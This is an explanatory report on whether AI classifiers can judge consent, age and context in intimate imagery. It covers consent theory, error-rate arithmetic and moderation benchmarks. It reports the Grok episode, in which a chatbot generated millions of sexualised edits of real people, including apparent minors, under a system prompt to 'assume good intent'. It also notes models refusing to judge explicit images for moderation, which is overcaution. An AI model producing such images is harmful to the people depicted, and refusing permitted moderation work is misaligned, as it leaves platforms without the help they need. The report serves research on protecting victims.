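# Using AI classifiers to judge consent and context in intimate imagery

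## The questions an automated system has to answer about an intimate image

Social media platforms, search engines and AI companies use software to deal with intimate images that someone has posted, or asked a model to make, against the will of the person shown. People upload more than any staff could review. The task is hard for software because the rules depend mostly on facts about people, such as what someone agreed to and how old they are, and the software often has little information beyond the picture.

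Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means intimate images of an identifiable adult, real or synthetic, that someone made or shared without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means material depicting the sexual abuse of a person under eighteen. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) divides the two by the age of the person depicted. Consent determines whether an intimate image of an adult is NCII, but it is never a defence for CSAM. NCII also requires a real person, since an explicit picture of an adult who does not exist violates nobody's consent, whereas some legal definitions of CSAM cover a wholly invented child. The law in England and Wales does so. American federal law is narrower. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that the constitution protects purely synthetic imagery unless it is obscene or depicts an actual,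 identifiable child, and the obscenity test depends on community standards and artistic value, which nobody can determine from the image alone.

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that activists object to the term "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" implies consent, and that "child pornography" has gone out of use because children cannot consent.

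### Five questions in one

To decide whether an image is allowed, a moderator must answer five questions. Is it intimate? Did the depicted person (the one it shows or appears to show) consent? Is it synthetic, meaning software generated or materially altered it? Is the depicted person real and identifiable? Is that person a minor?

Intimacy comes closest to being a visible property, since an image can show nudity and sexual activity, but someone first has to define what counts as intimate. Matlach, Oehmig and von Bredow (2026), in *Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) Abuse*, point out that NCII includes images of private but non-sexual situations, such as being in a changing room, and that definitions often ignore cultural and religious differences. They mention documented cases in which people used editing tools to remove Muslim women's hijabs. A bareheaded portrait is intimate for some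 women and ordinary for others. A system can therefore judge intimacy from the picture once someone has fixed a definition, but under some definitions it also needs to know who the woman is.

Consent is not visible in an image. Matlach and colleagues describe it as informed, voluntary, specific to a use and open to withdrawal at any time, so the same file can be unobjectionable at first and become NCII when an ex-partner reposts it.

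An automated system can sometimes determine whether an image is synthetic. Generating software can leave statistical traces, and some developers add a watermark, a signal in the image that marks it as a model's output. Finding a trace or watermark is good evidence that the image is synthetic, but finding neither proves little, because the traces may be too faint to detect and the developer may never have added a watermark. Knowing whether an image is synthetic also settles less than people tend to expect, because the law on intimate images in England and Wales does not distinguish between real and synthetic ones, and an adult can agree to a synthetic picture of herself.

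Determining whether the depicted person is real and identifiable requires comparing the image with something else, such as a reference photograph, a name in the caption, or the memory of someone who knows her. Mai and colleagues give the case of a man found with an AI-generated intimate image in a place where possessing NCII is a crime. The image is NCII if the woman in it is real, but not if she is fictional. They find that existing guidance does not specify how close the resemblance has to be or which features count (a tattoo can identify someone whose face is out of frame). An image can therefore be a likeness, meaning a recognisable representation of a particular person, without containing the information needed to establish that it is one.

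An image shows a person's age only roughly. Anyone can tell a small child from an adult, but no one can reliably tell a seventeen-year-old from a nineteen-year-old by appearance, and legal age depends on date of birth. A fully synthetic figure has no date of birth, so appearance is the only basis for judging its age.

An image is NCII if it is intimate, it shows a real, identifiable adult, and consent is missing, whether or not software made it. For CSAM, consent is irrelevant and age is the main question. The importance of whether the child is real varies by jurisdiction. A mistake about age therefore places an image under the wrong body of law.

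Researchers who study this material already divide the work this way. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of an online board where users ask one another for sexualised fakes, describes a chain of separate models. One kept only the sexually explicit images, another identified those that were fully synthetic, and a third identified photographs partly altered by software. None of the three tested for consent. The researchers could presume its absence because of where they had found the images. Where an image was found is part of its context, meaning the facts outside the image that bear on its status, such as who posted it, for whom it was made and what the depicted person agreed to.

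### One upload, from hash to appeal

Services differ in the order of their checks and in how much they automate, but a typical one handles an upload roughly as follows.

1. In hash matching, software computes a perceptual hash of the upload, a short code that comes out similar for similar-looking images, and compares it with a list of codes from images that people have already reported or judged abusive.
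2. If nothing matches, a classifier scores the image, and the service blocks it, publishes it or holds it for a closer look according to the score.
3. A human reviewer examines the doubtful cases, sometimes with the caption and the account's history to hand.
4. Once an image is up, the depicted person or a representative can send a removal request, on which American platforms must act within 48 hours if it is valid.
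5. An uploader who disputes a removal, or a person whose report the service refused, can appeal.

The depicted person usually knows better than anyone whether she consented, but in this sequence she first gets a say when she requests removal, after the image is already public. Even then, it may stay public for a while. In *Mapping the Burden*, Harlan, Jo and Crockett examined the reporting systems of seven large services, including Facebook, TikTok, Reddit and Google Search, and found that most favour keeping a reported image visible over removing it before they decide.

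### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier is a model that gives an item a label or a score, such as a probability of 0.93 that an image is sexually explicit. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system acts on any item that scores above it. A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text, so an operator can give it a written policy, the image and the caption, and ask whether the policy forbids the post. When the rules change, the operator can often just edit the written policy, whereas an ordinary classifier might need new training data.

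Both kinds of system make errors in two directions. A false positive is acceptable content wrongly flagged, and a false negative is abusive content wrongly missed. Suppose that people upload 10,000 images, of which 100 are abusive (the figures are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 80 | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Acceptable | 120 (false positives) | 9,780 | 9,900 |
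| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are abusive, here 80 out of 200, or 40%. Recall is the share of abusive items that the system flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is low because acceptable images outnumber abusive ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging only about one in eighty of them produces more wrong flags than correct ones. Accuracy is nearly worthless as a measure here, since the classifier in the table gets 98.6% of images right and one that never flagged anything would get 99%.

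Raising the threshold reduces the number of images wrongly flagged but misses more abusive ones. Suppose the stricter setting flags 75 images, 60 of them abusive. Precision rises to 80%, recall falls to 60%, and the number of abusive images missed doubles from 20 to 40. These figures alone don't show which setting is better.

The table also depends on somebody knowing which 100 images are abusive. A developer can build a classifier of explicit content without knowing this, because annotators can label explicitness from the picture alone. The classifier's precision then measures the share of flagged images that are explicit, and even a precision of 99% would not show how many of them were posted without consent.

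### The Grok episode

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence), has a public account on the social network X. In late December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users edit posted images with Grok in one click. Many users sexualised photographs of other people, mostly women, and the results appeared in public.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) gives the count that most later accounts repeat. The Center, a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as photorealistic sexualised images of people, which scales up to about three million, or 190 a minute. To find sexualised images of children, the researchers used an AI-assisted search and manually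 checked that the person was clearly under eighteen. They found 101, which scales up to about 23,000.

Sampling error barely affects the estimate of three million, but the figure for children rests on 101 images, so sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The AI tool had an F1 score of 95%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so neither can be lower than about 90%. If the tool did as well on this sample as in the test that produced that score, the true total is between 2.7 and 3.3 million, which leaves little serious doubt about the scale.

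The Center's definition of "sexualized" includes people in underwear or swimwear, which makes it broader than many definitions of an intimate image. The researchers did not have the prompts or the original pictures, and they say they did not assess consent. They also could not distinguish edited photographs of real people from figures Grok had made up from a text prompt. They therefore addressed two of the five questions, intimacy on a broad definition and age by appearance. They did not need to test whether the images were synthetic because they already knew that Grok had produced all of them.

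Other counts made at the time differed, mostly because of their methods. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images over nine days were sexualised images of women. They used one model to find images containing women and another to find sexual ones, checked a selection by hand, and left out men and children. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* covers 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, 53% of which showed people in minimal attire. It also reports that 2% showed someone who appeared to be under eighteen, four times the Center's share. The two percentages measure different things because the Center counted only sexualised images in which the person was clearly a child, while the 2% covers images of every kind. The 2% also relies on an age judgment by Google's Gemini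 vision model, according to AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added restrictions on undressing real people on 14 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on 15 January, and that some could still be opened at their direct URLs after X had removed the posts.

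The January estimate is still in use, but its meaning has changed. *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, describes all three million sexualised images as non-consensual. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), a 3 December article on the European Commission's unfinished investigation of X, calls the 23,000 images CSAM. Many of the images may well fit those descriptions, but the Center did not measure consent, its category for children includes swimwear, and its researchers took steps to avoid viewing CSAM.

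*States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under state consumer protection laws on 23 November 2026. Virginia's complaint cites Grok's published system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. According to the state, these instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply that someone is underage. Such instructions come close to deciding consent and age in the requester's favour before the system receives any image. The company said it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

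## Consent as a fact outside the image

Consent to an intimate image is a permission that one person gives another. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, explains consent with a traveller who needs to borrow a car to catch a flight. Taking the car without asking would wrong its owner. If the owner agrees, she gives up her claim that the traveller leave the car alone, so taking it no longer wrongs her in that way, though it might still be wrong for other reasons (perhaps her family needs the car that week). People likewise have a duty not to make or circulate an intimate image of someone, and only the person depicted can release them from it. A nominated proxy may agree to medical treatment for an unconscious patient but, as Benn (2025) points out in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, may not agree to pornography of her.

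Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, calls the range of actions that a permission covers its scope. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, gives the example of a friend who is allowed to stay in a holiday home while the owner is away, which leaves unclear whether the friend may bring a partner or a dog. The scope of permission for an intimate image is unclear in the same way. It covers a particular act, such as taking the picture or posting it, for a particular audience and length of time, but people seldom spell all of this out. The permission also has to come from someone in a position to give it. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, an encyclopedia entry, lists being informed, free and competent as the conditions that philosophers discuss.

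### Being photographed, sharing, publication and alteration

Consent to sex does not include consent to being recorded. Benn gives the example of hidden cameras in Airbnb rentals, where the guests consented to the sex but did not know about the camera. Similarly, consent to being photographed does not include consent to anyone else seeing the photograph.

Citron and Franks (2014), in *Criminalizing Revenge Porn*, describe a woman they call Jane, who let her boyfriend photograph her naked because he assured her that only he would see the picture. After they broke up, he posted it with her contact details on a site that specialised in such images, and strangers began to call her. The police told her they could do nothing. He might have faced prosecution if he had photographed her secretly, but in her state at the time it was legal to publish a photograph that she had agreed to pose for, even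 though she had agreed on the promise that it would stay private. Citron and Franks argue that people reason this way only about sex, and that nobody thinks a client who tells a financial adviser about her debts has agreed to let strangers know.

Altering a photograph requires separate consent from publishing it. A woman who posts a holiday photograph publicly has agreed to the publication of that photograph. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *AI/ML Deepfake Research is Misaligned with AI-Generated Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery*, use the term non-consensual modification for cases where someone keeps her likeness and changes the rest of the picture in ways she did not agree to. Benn argues that privacy cannot explain what is wrong here, because the original was public and contained nothing sexual, and the altered version reveals no fact about her private life. The altered version uses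 her image in a way she did not consent to.

Altered images can also involve a second person. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, notes that when someone puts a woman's face on another body, the body often belongs to a real performer who did not agree either. Benn thinks such a performer has a claim even if no viewer could recognise her, because the picture derives from a photograph of her. The usual definition of NCII requires an identifiable person, so it leaves her out.

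### A state of mind or a communicated act

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to give consent. On the mental state view, a person consents when she forms a certain attitude, roughly waiving her objection. Alexander holds this view in *The Ontology of Consent* (2014). For him, a nod or a signed form is only evidence of consent, although someone who acts without such evidence may be culpable. On the behavioural view, consent happens only when the person communicates it, or at least tries to.

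The main argument for the mental state view is that people value the power to consent because it lets them decide what others may do to them, and the decision is most fully theirs if nothing outside their own head can interfere with it. Renzo observes that if consent required the other person to receive and understand the message, a spam filter could prevent someone from consenting. This objection applies only to the most demanding behavioural view, since a spam filter cannot stop a person from trying to communicate. The philosopher Victor Tadros, whose argument Renzo reports, defends a version that requires only the attempt. He argues that a duty rules out certain options when a person is deciding what to do. Releasing someone from a duty therefore changes how they may deliberate, and nobody can intend to do that while keeping the release secret. *Permissive consent* similarly concludes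 that a person cannot complete an act of consent in her mind alone, because consent changes other people's reasons for acting.

Renzo replies with the example of a father who sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to steal money from his car. The father can't reach his son and doesn't want him to become a thief, so he silently waives his claim to the money. Renzo thinks the waiver succeeds, though he concedes that many readers will disagree. He holds that full consent requires both the state of mind and some sensitivity to it in the person who acts. Without that sensitivity, the consent is real but defective, and it creates a duty to apologise or explain. Others don't reduce consent to a single element. Goodin (2024), in *Consent as an act of commitment*, describes a mental act followed by an outward one, and *The Case for Consent Pluralism* argues that more than one kind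 of thing can turn a prohibition into a permission.

The dispute affects what a record could establish. Suppose a woman under no pressure texts her partner that he may post a picture, while inwardly she refuses. On Alexander's view she has not consented, and the text is misleading evidence. Dougherty holds that consent is behaviour that expresses a person's will, and that its public meaning prevails over private intentions, so on his view she probably has consented. If a service somehow obtained the whole conversation, it would have the consent itself on Dougherty's view, but only evidence of it on Alexander's. The service could not find the consent by examining the picture on either view.

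Even the conversation might not settle the scope of the consent. According to Dougherty, the scope depends on the evidence about how to interpret what the person said or did. This includes conventions, the history between the two people, and any evidence the other person had a duty to seek out, for instance by asking. How much evidence is enough depends on how harmful a misunderstanding would be. Woodard objects that this account is so demanding that the people involved could hardly apply it to their own disagreements. A moderator who knows neither of them would find it much harder to apply.

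### Contextual integrity

Jane's case also fits contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that does not begin with consent. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) introduced it to explain how surveillance in public places could violate privacy even when anyone present can see the same things, and *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) states it more fully. The theory holds that social life consists of settings, such as medicine, education and friendship, each with norms about how information should move. Privacy is the appropriate flow of information, and a flow that breaks the norms of its setting breaches it. Checking a flow against those norms requires specifying five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the condition on which it moves, called the transmission principle. In Jane's case,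 they are as follows.

| | The photograph taken for her boyfriend | The later post | Can software read it from the file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Jane | Jane | Only by comparison with something else |
| Type of information | Nude photograph | Nude photograph | Yes |
| Sender | Jane | Her ex-boyfriend | No |
| Recipient | Her boyfriend | Anyone | No |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | No restriction | No |

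The two flows differ in sender, recipient and transmission principle, none of which is in the file. They share the same subject and type of information, and the file does contain something about those. Nissenbaum maintains that a description missing any of these five parameters is ambiguous, and cites two large survey experiments she ran with Kirsten Martin as evidence that people then interpret it differently. So if a developer showed annotators only the pictures and asked them to label the ones posted without consent, hiring more annotators would not make the labels much better.

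Information can leave its original setting without a breach of privacy. When it is shared in a way that departs from the setting's established norms, Nissenbaum presumes that something is wrong, but then weighs the interests of the people affected, wider moral and political values, and the purposes of the setting. On this basis, a doctor may sometimes pass a patient's details to public health officials against the patient's wishes. Consent is only one of many "transmission principles", the conditions under which information is passed on. Others include confidentiality, notice and legal requirement. The theory can therefore allow a police officer to receive an intimate image as evidence even if the person depicted never agreed, which a rule based only on consent would wrongly forbid.

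Critics complain that the theory gives no determinate answers. Diamantis collects several versions of this complaint in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* and adds a practical objection, that the uncertainty would favour companies in court because they can afford to argue over norms in case after case. The complaint is weak for a picture like Jane's, since hardly anyone disputes the norm her boyfriend broke, but it is stronger where communities disagree about what is intimate.

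### The same-file argument

The claim that software cannot detect missing consent from an image rests on a short argument.

1. Whether a post is consensual depends on what the depicted person permitted, to whom and for how long.
2. The same file can therefore appear on one account with her consent and on another without it.
3. A classifier that receives only the file computes its score from the file, so identical files get identical scores.
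4. The two posts therefore get the same score, and at any threshold the system flags both or neither.

Premise 1 follows from any of the accounts of consent above. Premise 2 is common experience, since a woman may post a picture on her own account and an ex-partner may copy it to his. Premise 3 is close to a definition, though a system with some randomness could score the two posts differently, only by chance.

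One could try to answer this argument by recording consent in the file itself. In *Consent in the Age of AI* (DiResta, Klonick and colleagues, 2026), a podcast, the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles discusses cryptographically attaching a consent credential to an image, much as some companies already label AI output. She points out that this works only if platforms preserve the credential and respect it. The credential would also be copied along with the file, so one that recorded only that the woman agreed would be just as valid on the ex-partner's account. It would have to name the permitted accounts or audiences, and someone would have to be able to cancel it. The service would also have to check the posting account against those permissions, which means using information from outside the file.

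Because the same image can be posted with or without consent, no classifier that sees only the image can always be right, but one could still be useful. If images posted without consent tended to look different from the rest, a classifier could detect the difference and do better than chance, though it would still get one file wrong in every identical pair where only one was posted with consent. Concluding that it does no better than chance requires also assuming that an image's content is statistically unrelated to whether the person in it consented to the post.

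Suppose that this holds, and that people post 1,000 intimate images, 50 of them without consent. Take any rule that looks only at content, and let *r* be the share of the 50 that it flags. Because content is unrelated to consent, the rule will on average flag the same share of the other 950. It flags 50*r* images correctly and 950*r* wrongly, so its precision is

50*r* / (50*r* + 950*r*) = 50 / 1,000 = 5%.

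The *r* cancels out. Changing the threshold changes how many images the rule flags and has no effect on how often it is right.

| Share flagged (*r*) | Posted without consent and flagged | Posted with consent and flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| 40% | 20 | 380 | 5% |
| 80% | 40 | 760 | 5% |
| 100% | 50 | 950 | 5% |

Choosing images at random would work equally well. A better nudity detector would not help either, since all 1,000 images are already intimate.

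### Signs of missing consent in the picture

The independence premise is too strong as a description of real images. Some pictures contain signs that a camera was hidden or that the person was unable to consent. These signs are evidence but not proof, because consenting adults can stage a scene that looks the same, and a single frame may not show the difference.

Suppose that 10 of the 50 images posted without consent show signs of hidden filming, and that 10 of the other 950 are staged to look that way (these figures are also invented). A rule that flags all 20 has a precision of 50%, ten times better than chance, and would be useful if a person then reviewed each flagged image. However, its recall is only 20%. Of the 980 unflagged images, 40 lack consent, or about 4%, compared with 5% of the full set, so judging consent in those images is almost as hard as before.

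Weaker evidence about consent helps surprisingly little. If 50 of 1,000 images were posted without consent, and a rule flags a share *r* of those and a smaller share *s* of the rest, its precision is 50*r* / (50*r* + 950*s*). A rule that is twice as likely to flag an image posted without consent as one posted with it has a precision of 9.5%. For half of its flags to be correct, it would have to be nineteen times as likely.

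Signs of hidden filming or incapacity also miss cases like Jane's, because they bear on whether someone agreed to be photographed, and she did. Her picture shows a willing subject because she was willing when her boyfriend took it. A classifier trained to recognise willingness would therefore rate pictures like hers as the least likely to be abusive, although they are the kind of case that gave revenge porn its name. Apparent willingness is poor evidence even of consent to the photograph, since Citron and Franks report that abusers frequently coerce reluctant partners into making such images.

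The strongest clues about consent tend to be on the page around the image. In a survey of 1,244 people that Citron and Franks cite, more than half of the victims said their photographs had appeared beside their full name and social network profile, and more than a fifth said their email addresses and telephone numbers had appeared too. A model that can read the surrounding page has far more evidence than one that receives only the image file, although it is still inferring what the person agreed to.

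### A performer's work on someone else's account

People who sell intimate pictures of themselves have consented to publication on certain terms, for instance to subscribers on one site. When a stranger reposts the pictures elsewhere, that falls outside those terms and counts as NCII under a definition based on sharing without consent. Not all performers describe it that way. Redmiles reports that some of those her research covered saw reposting as theft of what they make for a living, while others saw it as both theft and the kind of sexual harm anyone else would feel.

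Contextual integrity helps explain why both reactions make sense. The subject and the picture are the same, and the recipients may be the same sort of people, but a condition of the sale no longer holds. For one performer that condition was mainly about money, while for another it was also a way to control who saw her. A moderator can't tell from the image which of them made it. A moderator also can't assume that every repost lacks permission, because performers advertise and may well want some of their pictures to be shared.

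Redmiles mentions the consent forms that American producers of commercial pornography have long used. Such a form is better evidence of consent than most couples will ever have, but it documents an agreement between a performer and a producer. A third party who posts the imagery may have no connection to either.

### Consent withdrawn later

Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, discusses a woman about to swing into a canyon on a rope. Earlier in the day she had told her boyfriend to push her if she could not bring herself to jump. At the edge she repeatedly told him not to, but he pushed her anyway, and afterwards she was glad. Sun argues that he pushed her without consent, because her refusal at the edge cancelled the earlier permission and being glad afterwards could not restore it.

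Sun argues that people never know enough about their future selves to make consent permanent. Someone can know everything about a dress and be well placed to agree to wear it today, but badly placed to promise to wear it in a year, because she may have changed by then. Consent that she can withdraw is valid until she withdraws it. Sun also gives an argument she considers more fundamental, that people have no authority to take away their future selves' power to protect their own bodies.

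Sun limits her conclusion to consent about the body, and accepts that consent about property can be permanent, as when someone gives a present. An intimate photograph doesn't fit neatly into either category. The argument from information applies well, since a woman who agrees to publication at twenty-two cannot know what work or family she will have at thirty-five. Looking at a photograph is not touching anyone, however, so the argument from the body is weaker here, and a buyer who paid for lasting rights will say that the picture is property. Still, the reasons for treating intimate images as special concern the person in them, which makes it hard to believe that a sale makes her consent permanent.

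If withdrawal does count, the same-file argument no longer needs two accounts. A picture of a woman may be on her partner's page, before the same audience, on Monday with her consent and on Tuesday without it. Monday's display was permissible, and her later withdrawal does not change that. The file, caption and account are all the same on both days, so a system would need to know that she had changed her mind. On the behavioural view, her request to take the picture down may itself be the withdrawal, while on the mental state view she may have withdrawn consent earlier, and other people learn of it through the request.

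### A clothed picture that is intimate in one community

All these cases assume that everyone agrees the image is intimate. Benn argues that a picture's surroundings can change what kind of picture it is. She cites the philosopher Michael Rea's observation that a nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe was not pornography in *Life* but would have been in *Hustler*. She therefore holds that someone needs a woman's consent to put a picture of her in a bikini on a site full of hard-core pornography, even if she was happy for people to see it elsewhere.

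Communities also differ on whether a bareheaded portrait is intimate. A guest at a women-only wedding party might photograph the others with their hair uncovered and later post the picture publicly. For those who cover their hair in front of men outside the family, the picture has reached the wrong audience. A classifier trained to find nudity would give it a low score, and lowering the threshold enough to catch it would mean flagging almost every portrait on the service.

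The critics of contextual integrity have a point here. Nissenbaum allows that norms vary between cultures, so the theory can explain why the post is wrong, but someone must first decide whether the relevant setting is the party, the women's religious community or the social network where the picture appeared. The party seems the best choice, since its norms applied when the guest took the picture. But the women there may not all have followed the same practice, and a moderator would have to ask which of them minded.

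## What models can infer when they are given context

The same-file argument applies to a classifier that receives only the image. A vision-language model can also read the caption, any reports and the platform's written rules, and some of that material bears on consent. How well models use it depends on the task. A model detects explicit content by labeling what is visible. To apply a written policy, it has to determine which rules cover a post and whether an exception applies. Detecting missing consent requires working out what people agreed to from whatever evidence accompanies the image. The evaluations described below give usable scores for the first two tasks, but they do not measure how well models detect missing consent, and a test that did would be very hard to build.

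### Detecting explicit content

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVision*, trained a vision-language model to screen images against a policy and return a category, with or without an explanation. To build one dataset, they used a classifier to pick out images that might be harmful from LAION-400M, a large public collection of images scraped from the web, and kept only those that four vision-language models all labelled as fitting their category. They also built a second, harder set of 2,863 hand-annotated images. SafeVision's accuracy was 92.0% on the first set and 91.3% on the second, well ahead of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

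These scores cover every category in the two sets, including violence and self-harm, so they are not scores for nudity alone. The 92.0% probably also overstates the model's performance, because the researchers kept only images on which four models agreed. That removed many of the ambiguous images, which a live service would still have to judge. The hand-annotated set avoids this problem, but software generated more than three quarters of its images.

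*VMODA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that uses existing models instead of training a new one. Software first sharpens the image, enlarges separate regions and extracts any text. A vision-language model then checks all of this against the rules. If it finds no violation, it writes several descriptions of the image, ranging from the objects in it to what it might imply, and a language model checks those too. The largest accuracy gain the researchers report over existing methods is 54.3%.

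Without the procedure, vision-language models overlooked small details and missed implied meanings. They sometimes refused to judge an image because their safety training had taught them to avoid explicit material. The researchers also found inconsistent or disputable labels in five popular test sets, and the maintainers of two have confirmed corrections. A difference of a point or two between systems' scores means little if people can't agree on the right answers.

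An overall score also doesn't show how errors are distributed across groups of people. If a tenth of the test images showed people from one group and SafeVision got 30% of those wrong, it could still reach 91.3% accuracy with an error rate of about 6% on the rest. Gender is also built into the categories. One of the 15 in the hand-annotated set is "Woman Breast", so a model has to decide whether someone is a woman before it can decide whether a bare chest counts as nudity, and if it gets the first wrong, it will get the second wrong too. To measure this kind of bias, researchers need test images labelled by gender, skin tone and body type, and a separate error rate for each group.

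### Applying a written policy

Bluesky is a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public, so researchers can compare models with a working moderation system. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 Bluesky posts. Two of the researchers labelled each post independently, and a third settled disagreements. The team then gave several models Bluesky's roughly 3,000-word policy and asked them to judge the same posts. The most realistic part of the test is a random sample of 1,000 posts, of which only 2.7% broke the rules.

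| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Since 2.7% is about 27 posts, one post changes recall by roughly four percentage points. The difference in recall between Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 is probably one post, but the models' lead over Bluesky's system is far too large to be this kind of noise. However, Bluesky's system flagged no acceptable posts in this sample, while almost half of Gemini 3.5's flags and more than two thirds of GPT-5.6's were wrong.

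The models did much better on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled, where all four reached an F1 of 0.92. But about 84% of those posts did break the rules, so flagging every one would have scored 0.91. The models' results on 1,000 similar posts that Bluesky had not labelled are more encouraging. The researchers judged about 35% of these to be violations, and the models' F1 scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.83.

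When given only the names and short definitions of the labels, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions to the policy roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. Given examples of earlier decisions instead, Gemini 3.5 did about as well (0.59), at around three times the cost. Llama Guard, a model trained specifically for safety, scored 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built on. Supplying the full policy did not close the gap.

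Models also apply the same rules differently. Gemma 4 often labelled adult content "sexual" or "figurative" where Qwen 3.5 chose "porn", a separate label on Bluesky, and the two models cited different parts of the policy. None of the nine Bluesky labels in the study concerns consent, so an F1 of 0.60 measures how well a model applies written rules to posts. A post that breaks only the rule against NCII could go undetected.

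### Noticing that context is missing

*RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when they lack a fact needed to decide a moderation case. The researchers broke the public policies of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 small rules and matched these to 2,166 image-text pairs. Experts judged that 360 of the 666 pairs involving nudity or sexualised content could not be decided without more context. The models had to say whether each case was decidable. If it was not, the researchers supplied the missing context and asked for a verdict.

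| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Say which rules a case meets | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Say whether there is enough information to decide | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Give a verdict once the context is supplied | 67.1 | 91.5 |
| Get every version of the same case right | 35.4 | 84.2 |

The first three rows are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 of each possible answer so that a common answer doesn't dominate. The last row is a percentage, and it matters most for intimate images. For this row, the researchers kept the image and text fixed and changed the stated audience or purpose, for example from general to medical. Judging consent is similar, because the verdict on a photograph has to change when the facts around it do. A model got credit for a case only if all its verdicts on it were correct, which the best model managed in about a third of cases.

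Lu and colleagues suggest that the strongest models force a decision when they ought to stay uncertain, but their figures only partly support this. They tested the models on the text alone, the image alone and the two together. When none of the three contained enough information, GPT-5.4 was right 10.6% of the time and the smaller InternVL3.5-8B 55.3%. When any one of them would have been enough, GPT-5.4 was still right only 16.2% of the time, less than one would expect from a model that always commits to an answer, and InternVL fell to 1.7%. InternVL seems to have tended to answer that information was missing, which raised its score when that was true.

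Models scored lower on rules that depended less on what is visible. LLaVAGuard, a model trained for safety, had the highest score on rules about content (83.7) but scored only 35.9 on rules about the purpose of a post. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped less, from 82.8 to 67.4. Spelling out the relevant rules, which had helped a lot on Bluesky, hardly improved how well the models judged whether they had enough information. The largest gain was 5.5 points, and GPT-5.4 got slightly worse. A detailed rule can specify how to use a fact, but the model still has to recognize when that fact is missing.

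The models tested date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The test is also easier in one respect than judging consent, because the researchers stated the missing context outright. A service dealing with a real post may get a sarcastic caption and a report that contradicts it. The researchers left out rules that depend on a user's private history, so the test doesn't show whether a model could learn something useful from an account's past behaviour.

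### Why consent is so hard to test

None of these four evaluations tests whether a model can tell if the depicted person agreed to the post. A direct test would need intimate images posted with and without consent, along with their captions, account histories and reports. It would also need a reliable consent label for each image, which usually only the depicted person could supply.

Existing collections of nude images are of little help. *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research* (Cintaqia, Arya and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 153 computer science papers that used real nude images and found none that discussed whether the people shown had consented. More than half of the papers reproduced example images, sometimes with faces visible, and five released their datasets publicly. Many researchers had gathered images from sites where NCII often circulates, and a fifth of those who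 made new datasets gave no source. A nudity detector trained on such a collection may therefore have learned from NCII that nobody had labelled as such. Adding the labels now would mean tracing the people in the pictures and using their images for another purpose they never agreed to.

A developer might label images by where they appeared, treating pictures from a forum for leaks as non-consensual and pictures from performers' own pages as consensual. A model could then score well by learning the differences between the sites, since performers' pictures may have better lighting or carry a logo. Its accuracy would fall sharply on performers' pictures that someone had copied to the forum.

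Cintaqia and colleagues propose a data trust, in which people knowingly contribute intimate images for research and help govern their use. This would be a much better source, and it could include some true cases of NCII if people whose pictures had been posted against their will chose to contribute them. But those willing to contribute might differ from the rest, and the captions and messages that provide context would often belong to the person who posted the picture, who would have little reason to share them.

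The law is another obstacle to testing. Mai and colleagues explain that researchers often cannot lawfully or ethically handle real NCII, so they test on proxies such as images of consenting adults. A 2026 law in England and Wales creates a defence for approved organisations that test whether AI systems can produce CSAM or NCII, but the defence is not yet in operation, and the United States has no equivalent. Testing moderation might still need separate permission, because it involves images that already exist.

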